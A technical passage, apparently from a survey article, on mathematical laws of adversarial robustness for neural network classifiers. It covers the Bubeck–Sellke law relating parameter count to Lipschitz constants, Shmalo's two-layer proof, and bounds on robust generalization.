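Random inputs on a high-dimensional sphere are almost certainly at least 1 apart if n is at most polynomial in d. Bubeck and Sellke place a bump at each training input, with a height equal to its label, and add up the bumps. If every bump falls to zero within a distance of 1/2, no two bumps overlap and L is 2. The training inputs and their labels determine the function, so it has n(d + 1) parameters, or about 154 million in the example. An L of order 1 therefore needs no more than about nd parameters, as the law predicts.

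With fewer parameters, the same construction works if the inputs are first projected onto p/n dimensions. This multiplies the distances between inputs by about √(p/(nd)), so the bumps have to be steeper by a factor of √(nd/p). With a million parameters, the projection has 20 dimensions, distances shrink to about 8% of their original size, and L is of order 12, as in the table. The method works as long as p/n is at least of order log n, because in fewer dimensions two inputs could land too close together.

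The bump network of Yu and colleagues also has about nd nonzero parameters.

### Why the parameters must be bounded

The counting step fails without a bound on the parameters' magnitude, because a single real number can store any amount of information in its digits. The memorizing network of Vardi and colleagues stores information this way, in weights far larger than any polynomial in n.

Bubeck and Sellke show that a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter can escape the law when that parameter is unbounded. They divide the unit sphere into 2^d cells according to the signs of the coordinates, leaving out thin strips along the boundaries. If n is at most 2^d/100, at least three quarters of the training inputs almost certainly lie outside the strips, each in a cell with no other input. There are 2^(2^d) ways to assign +1 or −1 to the cells, and each assignment extends across the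 strips to a function with L of order d^(3/2).

A theorem of Kolmogorov and Arnold implies that a two-layer network with a suitable activation function can represent each of these functions exactly. The single parameter determines which of them a third layer selects. For some value of this parameter, the network labels at least three quarters of the training inputs correctly.

With p = 1, the law would require an L of order √(nd). For d = 20 and n = 10,000, that is about 450, while d^(3/2) is about 90. The parameter may have to be as large as 2^(2^20), which has more than 300,000 digits. The activation function is so complicated that Bubeck and Sellke cannot describe it explicitly, and they leave open whether ordinary ReLU networks allow something similar. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) explains a separate conjecture for two-layer networks,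 which puts no limit on the weights and predicts an L of order √(n/m) at width m.

### Rough predictions for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with earlier experiments by Madry and colleagues, who trained networks of different sizes on MNIST to withstand attacks. Robust accuracy on the test images jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so nd is 47 million. If the images effectively vary in only 15 to 150 dimensions, nd is between about 1 and 10 million. That range is closer to the observed sizes than the classical rule of one parameter per training example, though the jump came at a fifth of the range's lower end.

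ImageNet has about 14 million images with roughly 200,000 numbers each. Bubeck and Sellke guess that the effective dimension of the images is about a hundred times smaller than 200,000, so a smooth fit would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The robustly trained ImageNet networks they knew of had between 100 million and 1 billion, so they suggest that networks may have been too small.

They call this comparison highly speculative, for several reasons:

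- Nobody knows the right effective dimension, which also depends on how spread out the images are.
- The labels have no obvious noise level. Bubeck and Sellke tentatively use the test error of a good ordinary network, a few percent on MNIST.
- The law connects training error with L, while the experiments measured robust accuracy on test images.
- The law uses the ℓ2 norm, while the attacks used ℓ∞.

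A low effective dimension is enough to undo the ImageNet prediction. Bubeck and Sellke cite a published estimate of about 40 for ImageNet, which makes nd 560 million, within the range of parameter counts of networks that already existed. Wu and colleagues report that a model with a million parameters can robustly fit CIFAR-10, although using the number of pixel values as d gives an nd of 154 million. Either the effective dimension of CIFAR-10 is very low or its labels contain too little noise for the law to apply.

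### Arbitrary bounded data

Wu and colleagues drop isoperimetry and assume only that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, in any norm. A Lipschitz function on such a ball still concentrates around its average, but the exponent in the probability bound no longer contains d. The rest of the proof is almost unchanged and shows that L is at least of order γ√(n/p).

Wu and colleagues' lower bound on the Lipschitz constant L, which is γ√(n/p)/32 before logarithms, hardly restricts L. They observed that any fit below the noise level needs a minimum number of parameters p, whatever its Lipschitz constant. Peter proves a version with explicit constants, in which p times its logarithmic factor must, with high probability, exceed nγ²/1,024. Substituting this into the lower bound gives a value of about 1 at most, and any function that takes the values +1 and −1 on a ball of diameter 2 already has an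 L of at least 1.

Wu and colleagues conclude that about n parameters may be enough for a smooth fit on general data. Their result is a lower bound, which cannot show that a number of parameters is enough, and isoperimetric data in the same ball still require about nd. They also say that their bound confirms the two-layer conjecture for polynomial weights, but it uses the number of parameters p where the conjecture uses the width m. A two-layer network has about md parameters, so their bound is weaker than the conjectured one by a factor of √d.

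The second result assumes nothing about the parameters and holds for every function, including networks of unlimited size. No function can have an expected error below σ² on new data, so a training error of σ² − γ means a gap of at least γ between the two errors. For functions with Lipschitz constant L on the ball, this gap is at most of order L/n^(1/d), so L must be at least of order γn^(1/d). This bound grows with n because noisy labels become harder to fit smoothly as the inputs get closer together.

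In high dimensions the crowding is negligible. With n = 50,000, n^(1/d) is 224 for d = 2 but only 2.1 for d = 15 and 1.004 for d = 3,072. The bound matters only when n is exponentially large in d, and then L cannot be small, however many parameters the network has.

### Data with heavier tails

Peter replaces isoperimetry with a weaker condition that covers log-concave distributions, whose densities have concave logarithms. These include Gaussians, uniform distributions on convex bodies, and the Laplace distribution, whose tails fall off exponentially, more slowly than a Gaussian's. A vector of independent Laplace variables is not isoperimetric for any finite c. Under Peter's condition, the probability that an L-Lipschitz function deviates from its average by at least t is at most 2 · exp(−√d · t/(√c · L)).

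The law still holds in the same form, with L at least of order γ√(nd/p), if the class of functions is not too large. Peter's condition is Q ≤ 61n, where Q is p · log(48WJ/γ) plus a small term for the probability of failure. The union bound works only if each function's probability of fitting the noise is smaller than about exp(−Q). With exponential tails, this probability may not fall fast enough once Q is much larger than n.

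Without the condition, Peter proves that L is at least of order γ√d · n/(n + Q). When Q is far above n, this is the original bound multiplied by a factor of order √(n/Q). Peter also constructs log-concave data for which some functions come within a constant factor of the weaker bound, so the loss is unavoidable in the worst case. The construction requires Q to be more than 2^28 · n and the dimension to be exponential in Q. Peter leaves open what happens when Q is between 61n and 2^28 · n, and whether the loss can occur in moderate dimensions.

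The condition fails at the network sizes where the original law is most striking. The logarithm in Q is at least 3.9, so the condition limits p to about 16n, or 790,000 parameters in the example with 50,000 inputs. Under the original law, a bounded L would require about 154 million parameters, far above this limit. At that size, only the weaker bound applies, and it shows just that Q must be at least of order n√d, or about 2.8 million. Peter's theorem keeps the rate √(nd/p) for small networks, but it does not establish that a smooth fit to log-concave data requires a factor of d more parameters.

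The constant c depends on the answer to a question in convex geometry. In 1995 Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits conjectured that, among all cuts that divide a convex body into two large parts, a flat cut has the smallest area up to a universal factor. An equivalent form of the conjecture is that the Poincaré constant is bounded by a universal constant for all log-concave distributions with variance 1 in every direction, whatever the dimension. A distribution's Poincaré constant is the smallest C for which the variance of every function is at most C times its mean squared slope. A bounded C gives the exponential concentration that Peter needs.

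Klartag's earlier bound on C grows like log d, which weakens Peter's law by a factor of √(log d) in L. At d = 3,072 this factor is about 2.8. *Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits conjecture* (2026) completes the proof of the conjecture for all log-concave distributions, which removes the factor. The condition Q ≤ 61n remains because Peter's counterexample is log-concave.

### Average distance to the decision boundary

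A large global L does not imply low robust accuracy. Suppose a function closely follows the average label g, except for a narrow spike at each mislabelled training input, where it changes to the wrong label within a distance of 0.01. Its L is above 100, but on the sphere in 3,072 dimensions, a new input is almost always more than 1 away from every training input, so the spikes hardly affect robust accuracy. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data with an exponentially small mean squared slope.

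von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replace L with a quantity that such spikes barely affect. Their class stability S is the average ℓ2 distance from an input to the nearest point with a different predicted label. It depends only on the predicted labels, so rescaling the score does not change it, and it also makes sense for classifiers that have no continuous score.

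Their first theorem covers a finite set of classifiers. The symbol p now stands for the logarithm of the number of classifiers, and it must be at least n. The theorem assumes that the inputs are isoperimetric and that every classifier in the set has an expected error of at least some R* > 0. If a classifier's error rate on the training data is at least γ below R*, then with high probability its stability is at most of order (1/γ) · √(p/(nd)) or 1/√d, whichever is larger. Such a classifier can therefore have a stability of order 1 only if p is at least of order nd. In the example with p = n, its average distance to the boundary is of order 0.018.

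The restriction to finite sets is less severe than it sounds, because a computer stores each weight with a fixed number of bits. With 32 bits per weight, the natural logarithm of the number of possible networks is at most about 22 times the number of weights.

Extending this to continuous parameters requires a different measure. For the scores w · tanh(x) on a line, with w between −1 and 1, changing w from slightly positive to slightly negative flips every label except at x = 0. The boundary stays in the same place, so the stability does not change. Nearby parameters can therefore give opposite classifiers even when both are very stable, and the counting step fails.

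To avoid this, von Berg and colleagues use the average radius guaranteed by the global Lipschitz constant, which is the average of |f(x)|/L. They prove a similar bound for this average, up to logarithms. The average is never larger than the true average distance to the boundary and can be much smaller, as with the steep score on the line. For continuous parameters, the theorem therefore limits the radius that L can certify, but the boundary may be farther away.

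Von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 units on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until they reached at least 99% training accuracy. They estimated S by attacking each image with ℓ2 perturbations of size up to 2 and recording the smallest one that changed the label. Stability rose with width and then levelled off, as did test accuracy. Stability rose similarly in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and in networks on MNIST whose units jump from 0 to 1. The usual weight norms did not track test accuracy in this way.

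The estimates of S have errors in both directions. An attack can miss a closer point with a different label, which makes the estimate too large. Images that no attack could flip count as having a distance of 2, which makes the estimate too small, mainly for the widest networks.

These results agree with the law but barely test it. The researchers added no label noise, and with clean labels a small network could be stable too. The widest fully connected network on CIFAR-10 had about 36 million parameters, less than a quarter of nd, and the fully connected networks reached only about 50% test accuracy. Von Berg and colleagues explain the plateau by arguing that the best available classifier has a limited distance to its boundary. The law sets only an upper limit on S, so it neither predicts nor excludes a plateau.

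Von Berg and colleagues also varied how concentrated the data were, using Gaussian inputs with 784 coordinates and labels from a linear rule. When the isoperimetric constant c was of order 1, stability rose with width and levelled off as before. With larger variances, stability no longer rose steadily and fell for the widest networks. More parameters can therefore accompany lower stability when the data are not concentrated enough, although they say that confirming this would take more widths and more complex data.

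### Large networks can still be fragile

Having nd parameters makes a smooth fit possible, but training may still produce a fit that is not smooth. The bumps in the matching construction are centered exactly on the training inputs, and the proof does not imply that an ordinary training method would place them there.

*Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023) studies this for two simplified models of trained networks, using its own measure of sensitivity to the input. The first is a random features model, in which the first layer keeps its random initial weights and training adjusts only the output weights. According to Peter's summary, this model stays fragile however many parameters it has. The second is a neural tangent kernel model, which approximates a network by a function that is linear in the changes to its weights. If its activation function is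 even, meaning it gives the same value for z and −z, this model becomes robust once p reaches about nd, as the law allows.

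## Two-layer networks with unrestricted weights

The universal law of Bubeck and Sellke assumes that the weights are not too large, and a three-layer network with unbounded weights can violate it. An earlier conjecture, from Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj's *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* (2020), implies that two-layer networks cannot. The conjecture stayed open for networks with unrestricted weights.

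### The conjecture

A two-layer network of width m computes

f(x) = a₁ψ(w₁ · x + b₁) + … + aₘψ(wₘ · x + bₘ),

where ψ is the activation function, such as ReLU. The inputs are n random points on the unit sphere in d dimensions, and the labels are coin flips between +1 and −1. According to the conjecture, for any Lipschitz activation and with high probability over the data, every such network that fits all the labels has

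L ≥ c · √(n/m)

for some constant c > 0, whatever the size of its weights. Here L compares only points on the sphere, using the straight-line distance between them.

The network has about md parameters, so the conjectured rate √(n/m) is the same as the universal law's √(nd/p). About n/d units are enough to fit random labels, but under the conjecture L must then be at least of order √d. Reducing L to order 1 would require about n units, one for each training input. With n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, this means about 50,000 units instead of about 16.

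Bubeck and colleagues also conjectured the converse, that for some activation a network can achieve this rate at every width between about n/d and n. They proved it for about n units. For about n/d units, they proved an approximate version that requires n to be close to an even power of d. For widths in between, they constructed ReLU networks with L of order (n/m) · log d, in which each unit handles a group of n/m inputs with the same label. At 1,000 units, n/m is 50, while the conjectured √(n/m) is about 7.

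### Early evidence

The lower bound is easiest to prove when m is smaller than d and n is close to d. The output then depends on the input only through its projection onto the m directions w₁, …, wₘ. Whichever directions the network uses, inputs with opposite labels are typically only about √(m/d) apart after the projection. The output has to change by 2 over that distance, so L is at least of order √(d/m).

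This argument also gives an upper bound on the perturbation an attacker needs. If x and x′ are inputs with opposite labels, adding the projection of x′ − x to x produces a point with the same projection as x′, so the network gives it the same label as x′. A perturbation of order √(m/d) is therefore enough to change the label, provided the perturbed input may leave the sphere.

Bubeck and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks to fit random labels on 10,000 Gaussian inputs, with d between 10 and 5,000, and recorded the steepest slope at 1,000 random points. This slope stayed roughly constant as d grew when the networks had one unit per input, but grew in proportion to √d when they had 10n/d units, as the conjecture predicts. Random points can miss the steepest places, so these slopes may be well below L.

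*A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (Husain and Balle, 2021) derived the conjectured rate for two-layer networks with bounded weights. The universal law later gave the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, for weights that grow at most polynomially with n and d.

### Why covering the weights fails

The proof of the universal law requires a finite set of parameter settings such that every network in the class is close to a network with one of those settings. No such set exists when the weights are unbounded.

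But large weights need not produce a complicated function. For example,

1,000,001 · ReLU(x₁) − 1,000,000 · ReLU(x₁) = ReLU(x₁).

The left side has huge weights and the right side has a weight of 1, but both define the same function, with L = 1. A cover of the weights would have to cover both sets of weights, while a cover of the functions has to cover this function only once.

Shmalo's *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* uses this to prove the conjecture, up to one logarithm, for ReLU and every other continuous activation made of finitely many straight pieces. For ReLU networks that fit labels with fit margin γ, the theorem gives

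L ≥ c · γ · √(n / ((m + 1) · log(C(m + 1)nd/γ)))

with high probability, for unspecified positive constants c and C. It requires d ≥ 3 on the sphere and n to be at least of order 1/γ². A version for Gaussian inputs measures L on the ball of radius 2, which contains all the inputs with high probability if d is large compared with log n.

The logarithm matters at realistic sizes. The table uses n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, sets c, C and γ to 1, and ignores the difference between m and m + 1.

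| Width m | Conjectured bound on L | Bound with the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 56 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| 50,000 | 1 | 0.18 |

Fitting opposite labels on random inputs already requires L to be at least about 1.4, so even with these generous constants, the theorem gives a stronger bound only for networks with fewer than about 1,000 units.

### One crease per hyperplane

The proof begins by rewriting the network without changing the function it computes. A ReLU unit is zero on one side of the hyperplane w · x + b = 0 and linear on the other, so its graph has a kink along that hyperplane. A unit whose activation has K straight pieces can be replaced by a linear function plus at most K − 1 ReLU units.

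The rewriting takes three steps:

- Scale each w to length 1 and move its length into the output weight. The unit becomes α · ReLU(u · x − t), where u has length 1 and t gives the position of the hyperplane.
- If a hyperplane misses the ball or sphere that contains the data, the unit is linear or zero there. Move it into a separate linear part, v · x + c.
- If several units share a hyperplane, merge them by adding their coefficients. Units that face opposite ways can first be turned around with the identity ReLU(−z) = ReLU(z) − z, which adds only a linear term.

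For instance, 5 · ReLU(x₁) + 3 · ReLU(−x₁) becomes 8 · ReLU(x₁) − 3x₁. Rewriting the network this way gives a linear function plus at most m ReLU units with distinct hyperplanes and nonzero coefficients α₁, α₂ and so on.

### Why no other unit can cancel a crease

Any two of these hyperplanes are either parallel or meet in a set of lower dimension, as two planes in space meet in a line. If one of the hyperplanes passes through the inside of a ball, finitely many such sets cannot cover the part inside, so that part contains a point that lies on none of the other hyperplanes. Every other unit is linear near that point.

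Along the line through the point perpendicular to the hyperplane, the score has slope β before the crossing and β + α after it, because only one unit switches on. The score is L-Lipschitz, so both slopes lie between −L and L, and their difference α is at most 2L in absolute value.

If two units have coefficients +10,000 and −10,000 and their hyperplanes are parallel and a small distance apart, the units nearly cancel outside the gap between the hyperplanes. Inside the gap, only one unit is active and the score has a slope of 10,000. Large coefficients that remain after the rewriting therefore make L large.

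On the sphere, the path through the crease must follow the surface, so it crosses the hyperplane at an angle. The change in slope is α√(1 − t²), and the bound becomes |α|√(1 − t²) ≤ 2L. When t is close to 1, the coefficient can be much larger than L, but the unit is then active only on a small cap of the sphere, where ReLU(u · x − t) is at most 1 − t. The unit's output is therefore at most 2L√(1 − t) in size, which is also small.

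### From bounded creases to a finite cover

The linear part is also bounded, because it equals the score minus the ReLU units, and both of these are bounded. A network that fits the data has a score between −2 and 2 on at least one training input, so its Lipschitz constant limits the score everywhere on the ball or sphere. On the ball of radius 2, for example, the length of v is at most L(1 + 2m).

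The rewritten parameters lie in a region whose size depends on L, m and d but not on the original weights. A finite grid in this region gives a cover of the functions, and the logarithm of the cover's size is of order md · log(md(2 + L)/γ).

The rest follows the proof of the universal law, with this cover replacing the cover of the weights. Some function in the cover can fit the noise with reasonable probability only if md times the logarithm is at least of order ndγ²/L². The factor d cancels, so L must be at least of order γ√(n/m) divided by the square root of the logarithm.

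The bound depends on the number of distinct creases, so extra units that share a hyperplane do not weaken it. Shmalo proves a version for networks of any width whose function has at most n distinct creases, with the number of creases in place of m. A ReLU convolutional layer followed by a linear output has at most as many creases as the number of filters times the number of positions where the layer applies them.

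### The circle and smooth activations

The coefficient bound fails on a circle, where d = 2. A unit's crease is a line that meets the circle in only two points, and the creases of other units can pass through the same points, so the crease may have no point on the circle where the other units are linear.

Shmalo's counterexample uses four points A, B, C and D in order around part of the circle, with A close to B and C close to D. Four ReLU units are active on the arcs AD, BD, BC and AC, with signs +, −, + and −. Two arcs with opposite signs end at each point, so the changes in slope cancel. As B approaches A and C approaches D, the function becomes arbitrarily flat while the coefficients stay about the same size.

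This shows that the method fails, but it does not refute the conjecture. Among n random points on a circle, neighbours are on average about 2π/n apart, and about half of the neighbouring pairs have opposite labels. Fitting the labels exactly requires an L of at least about n/π, which is far more than √(n/m).

Smooth activations cause a more serious problem because they have no creases. Consider the two-unit network

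(ψ(u · x + η) − ψ(u · x)) / η.

Its output weights are 1/η and −1/η. If ψ is smooth, then as η shrinks, the function approaches the derivative of ψ and its Lipschitz constant stays bounded, while the weights grow without limit. With ReLU in place of ψ, the same formula gives a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a distance η, so the Lipschitz constant grows along with the weights.

### What remains unproved

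For general Lipschitz activations, Shmalo gives a separate argument based on projections. A network of width m with an added linear term depends on at most m + 1 directions. If many inputs are projected onto so few dimensions, some pair with opposite labels must be close together. On the sphere, this proves the conjecture without a logarithmic factor for widths 1 and 2 when n is at least of order d · log(nd). For width 3, the proof also requires d to be at least of order log(nd). For wider networks, the method gives the conjectured rate only in limited ranges of d, and it fails when d exceeds about n/(m · log(nd)).

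The logarithm may be an artefact of the proof. Shmalo removes n from it when n is at least of order md² · log(md), but 50,000 inputs with 3,072 coordinates are far too few to meet that condition, since d² alone is 9.4 million. For widths from n divided by a power of log n up to n/4, he shows that the version without a logarithm would follow from one unproved estimate of how well certain ReLU units can match random labels.

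It is also unknown whether two-layer networks much narrower than n can achieve the conjectured rate. Shmalo trained ReLU networks on 192 random inputs in 24 dimensions, with a penalty on an upper bound for L. Increasing the width from 24 to 384 lowered the measured L only from 5.52 to 4.75, while √(n/m) fell from 2.83 to 0.71. This result gives little support to the converse conjecture but does not refute it, because the training may not have found the smoothest fit.

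### A smooth network with two units per input

Shmalo's construction gives an explicit network of width about n with an L of order 1. It works for any n points on the unit sphere whose pairwise inner products are at most 1/8 in absolute value. The squared distance between two points on the sphere is 2 minus twice their inner product, so these points are at least √1.75 ≈ 1.32 apart. Random points satisfy the condition with high probability if d is a large enough multiple of log n. For 50,000 points in 3,072 dimensions, the probability is above 99%.

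Each training input xᵢ gets a bump that depends only on the inner product s = xᵢ · x:

bump(s) = 4 · ReLU(s − 3/4) − 4 · ReLU(s − 1).

The bump is 0 for s up to 3/4 and then rises linearly to 1 at s = 1. The network sums the bumps, each multiplied by its label yᵢ between −1 and 1, so it has 2n hidden units.

The network fits every label. At xᵢ, the inner product with xᵢ itself is 1, so the bump for xᵢ equals 1. The inner product with every other training input is at most 1/8, so all the other bumps are 0 and the output is yᵢ.

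**The bumps do not overlap.** Suppose a point x on the sphere had an inner product above 3/4 with both xᵢ and xⱼ. Then (xᵢ + xⱼ) · x would exceed 3/2, so xᵢ + xⱼ would be longer than 3/2. But its squared length, 2 + 2xᵢ · xⱼ, is at most 9/4, so its length is at most 3/2.

**L is below 5.** Let θ be the angle between x and xᵢ, so s = cos θ. Moving along the surface changes s at a rate of at most sin θ = √(1 − s²). Where the bump is rising, s is at least 3/4, so this rate is at most √7/4. The bump multiplies it by 4, which gives a slope of at most √7 ≈ 2.65. Since no two bumps overlap, the slope of the whole network along the surface has the same bound. The distance along the surface is at most π/2 times the straight-line distance, so L is at most (π/2) · √7 ≈ 4.16.

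On the sphere, s never exceeds 1, so the second ReLU in each bump is always zero. Removing it leaves a network with only n units that computes the same function on the sphere. Bubeck and colleagues had already used a network of this kind. Its bumps were narrower, starting at s = 0.9, and its L was at most 10.

### The guaranteed radius and the actual one

With labels of +1 and −1, the margin at every training input is 1. A Lipschitz constant below 5 therefore guarantees that the sign of the score stays correct within a distance of 1/5 = 0.2. The actual distance on the sphere is much larger. At distance z from xᵢ, the inner product is 1 − z²/2, so for a positive label the score is

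4 · (1 − z²/2 − 3/4) = 1 − 2z².

The bump reaches zero at z = √0.5 ≈ 0.71. At a distance of 0.2, where L = 5 would allow a score of zero, the score is still 0.92. The bump is almost flat near its peak and steepest at its edge, but the guarantee is calculated as if the score fell at the steepest slope all the way from the peak. Even the best possible constant would leave a gap, because L cannot be below √7, the slope at the edge of a bump. No global constant can therefore guarantee a distance greater than 0.38.

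For some datasets, 0.71 is the largest possible radius on the sphere. If two inputs with opposite labels have an inner product of 1/8, the point halfway between them on the sphere has an inner product of 3/4 with both. That point is 0.71 away from each input, and a continuous score cannot be both positive and negative there.

These figures apply only to perturbations that stay on the sphere. An attacker who can leave the sphere needs a distance of 0.25, because moving from xᵢ to 0.75xᵢ reduces the inner product to 3/4 and the score to zero. Inside the unit ball, the network has a Lipschitz constant of 4, which guarantees a radius of 0.25. This global bound is therefore tight when perturbations can leave the sphere, but too low by a factor of about three when they must stay on it.

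The factor can be made as large as one likes with a steeper bump. Replace each bump with

1,000 · ReLU(s − 0.75) − 1,000 · ReLU(s − 0.751).

This still equals 1 at its own training input and 0 at all the others, and it is positive in exactly the same region. The actual radii remain 0.71 on the sphere and 0.25 off it. But the slope at the edge of the bump is now about 661, so the radius L guarantees on the sphere is at most 0.0015, less than 1/460 of the actual radius.

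Shmalo's theorem bounds only L, so it does not show that a narrow network is fragile at its training inputs. The projection argument for widths below d gives a stronger conclusion because it constructs the perturbation that changes the label.

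## Robustness on unseen inputs

A network that correctly labels every point in the balls around its training inputs can still fail in the balls around new inputs, because new inputs almost never fall inside the training balls. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031, each ball is a cube with sides of 0.062, so 50,000 of them have a total volume of at most 50,000 × 0.062^d in d dimensions. This bound is 192 times the area of the unit square in two dimensions, but only 4 × 10^−8 of the volume of the unit cube in ten dimensions and about 10^−3705 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image.

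Images do not fill the cube evenly, so the last figure overstates the problem. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) measured how the distance from a CIFAR-10 test image to the nearest training image shrinks as the training set grows. If the data vary in k independent directions, this distance should be proportional to n^(−1/k), where n is the number of training images. The measurements fit a k of about 28, which means that halving the distance would take 2^28, or about 270 million, times as many images. They estimate that reducing the ℓ2 distance to about 1 would take at least 10^31 images. That distance is still about seven times the perturbation radius they use, 36/255 ≈ 0.14.

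A classifier can be perfectly robust on its training set and still be fragile on new inputs. Li and Li (2023) construct an example in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*. They start with a fragile classifier that labels almost every unperturbed input correctly. Within distance ε of each training input, they replace the classifier's output with that input's label, and they leave it unchanged everywhere else. If the classes are more than 2ε apart, the modified classifier is perfectly robust on the training set and still has high standard accuracy on new inputs, but it is as fragile around those inputs as before. A ReLU network can approximate it with about nd more parameters than the fragile classifier needs, where n is the number of training examples and d is the input dimension.

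The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Yang and colleagues has a milder form of the same problem, withstanding attack far more often on training images than on test images. Long training can widen this gap through robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy peaks and then declines on test data while it keeps rising on training data. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that this effect is weaker at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 than at larger radii such as 8/255.

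### Networks of exponential size

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, studied how large a ReLU network must be to have low robust error on a whole population. Suppose the two classes are sets in the d-dimensional unit cube with half-separation r, in the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. Ignoring constants and logarithms, they prove three bounds:

- **Training set:** for any n training inputs and any ρ below 1/2, a network with about nd parameters has zero robust training error.
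- **Population, upper bound:** for any two such classes and any ρ below 1, a network with about ((1 − ρ)r)^(−d) parameters has zero robust test error.
- **Population, lower bound:** for any ρ between 0 and 1, there are two such classes, separable by a flat boundary, on which every network with fewer than about (2r)^(−(d − 1)/6) parameters has a robust test error of at least a constant times μ.

The number μ measures how evenly the distribution covers the two classes. Every region must have at least μ times the probability it would have under a uniform distribution, so μ is 1 when the distribution is uniform.

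The upper bound comes from approximating a distance-based classifier like that of Yang and colleagues. The classifier's score has Lipschitz constant 1/r and keeps a margin of at least 1 − ρ after any allowed perturbation, so an approximation with error below 1 − ρ still has the right sign. The score changes by at most 1 − ρ over a distance of (1 − ρ)r. A grid with about that spacing is therefore fine enough to approximate the score to the required accuracy, and it has about ((1 − ρ)r)^(−d) cells.

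A two-dimensional example shows the idea behind the lower bound. Ten points lie at x₁ = 0.1, 0.2, …, 1.0, each with a height x₂ of either 0.501 or 0.499. The higher points are positive and the lower ones are negative. The line x₂ = 0.5 classifies them perfectly, but an attacker who can change the height by 0.001 can move every point onto that line. A robust classifier must therefore determine the label at each of the ten positions from x₁ alone.

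Of the d coordinates, each of the first d − 1 can take K values, where K is 1/(2r) rounded down. This gives K^(d − 1) positions, any two at least 2r apart in the ℓ∞ norm. At each position, the last coordinate is slightly above or below 1/2, in any pattern across the positions. If networks with p parameters could be robust for every pattern, they would shatter the K^(d − 1) points where the last coordinate is exactly 1/2. Every network with p parameters, whatever its architecture, fits inside one larger network with about p³ parameters, whose VC dimension is at most of order p⁶. Robustness for every pattern therefore requires p to be at least of order K^((d − 1)/6).

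If errors are allowed on up to 10% of the points, one network can fit several patterns, but only those that differ from its own labelling in at most 10% of positions. Exponentially many different labellings are therefore still necessary, and from this count Li and colleagues derive a VC dimension of at least K^(d − 1)/20.

Standard accuracy is easy to achieve on the same data. Li and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time algorithm can learn a flat boundary with standard error at most β from about d/β² examples. They assume that a flat boundary separates the classes because separation by distance alone allows pairs of classes that require an exponentially large network even for perfect standard accuracy, which is unlike what people see in practice.

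### Data on a low-dimensional surface

Li and colleagues also consider data on a k-dimensional surface, or manifold, inside the cube, with k much smaller than d, as is probably the case for photographs. For suitably smooth surfaces and ℓ∞ perturbations, a network with about

(√d / ((1 − ρ)r))^(k′)

parameters has zero robust error, where k′ is of order k log d. They summarise this as exp(O(k)), since the exponent grows with k, apart from logarithmic factors, instead of with d.

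This upper bound covers only perturbed inputs that stay on the surface. An attacker who changes pixels freely will usually produce inputs off the surface, so the theorem does not guarantee robust accuracy as defined for image classifiers. The bound is also far too large to be useful. With k = 28 and the CIFAR-10 values d = 3,072, r = 0.106 and ρ = 0.29, it is about 10^80 parameters even if the exponent is only k.

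Li and colleagues also prove that on a broad family of surfaces, some pairs of classes require a network with at least about (2r√(d/k))^(−k/2) parameters. For fixed 2r√(d/k) below 1, this bound grows exponentially in k, so a low-dimensional surface makes the exponent smaller, but the growth is still exponential. When 2r√(d/k) is above 1, the bound is less than one parameter. With the CIFAR-10 values of d and k, this happens once r exceeds 0.048. The measured half-separation is more than twice that, so the bound does not restrict networks for CIFAR-10.

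### From some distribution to images

At the same values, the lower bound for the full cube would be about 10^308 parameters, since r = 0.106 gives K = 4 and the bound is 4^(3,071/6). People recognise slightly altered photographs with brains that have far fewer connections, so image labels cannot be this hard to represent.

The theorem guarantees only that hard classes exist. In its construction, knowing the label at one position gives no information about the label at the next, whereas similar photographs usually show similar things. In discussing their result for classes that are merely separated, Li and colleagues warn that real data may have additional structure that makes robust classification possible. They nevertheless conjecture that the low robust test accuracy of current networks comes from limited expressive power and not from the training algorithms, though their theorems do not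 establish this for images.

The lower bound implies that a network of moderate size may be unable to classify two classes robustly, even if the classes are well separated and a simple classifier has perfect standard accuracy.

### When the training data reveal too little

Even a network of unlimited size has to learn the right labels from a limited number of examples. Prach and Lampert prove that this can be impossible, using a distribution much like the one above. Each of the first d − 1 coordinates is randomly +1 or −1, and a fixed rule assigns a label to every combination. The last coordinate is the label multiplied by a tiny number δ.

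The rule itself gives 100% robust accuracy at every radius below 1. The sign of the last coordinate gives 100% standard accuracy, but an attacker can set that coordinate to zero with a perturbation of size δ. If the rule was chosen at random, the training examples contain no information about combinations missing from them, so any learning method can only guess on those combinations under this attack.

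With 50,000 training examples, 23 coordinates are enough to make robust learning fail. There are 2^22 (about 4.2 million) combinations, and the training set contains at most 1.2% of them, so no learning method can average more than 50.6% robust accuracy over all rules.

Prach and Lampert also prove that exponentially many examples are enough. If some classifier is perfectly robust at ℓ∞ radius δ on data in the d-dimensional unit cube, the nearest-neighbour classifier reaches an average robust accuracy of 99% at radius δ/2 with 37 · ⌈1/δ⌉^d examples.

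The proof divides the cube into (1/δ)^d boxes with sides of at most δ. If a box has probability q, the chance that a test input lies in it but none of the n training inputs do is q(1 − q)ⁿ, which is at most 1/(en), where e ≈ 2.718. The sum over all boxes is at most 1/(37e), or about 1%. Any other test input has a training input of its own class within δ, and every input of the other class is at least 2δ away. The nearest-neighbour label therefore stays correct under perturbations smaller than (2δ − δ)/2 = δ/2. At δ = 0.1 and 3,072 coordinates, the theorem requires more than 10^3072 examples.

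### Varying the amount of data

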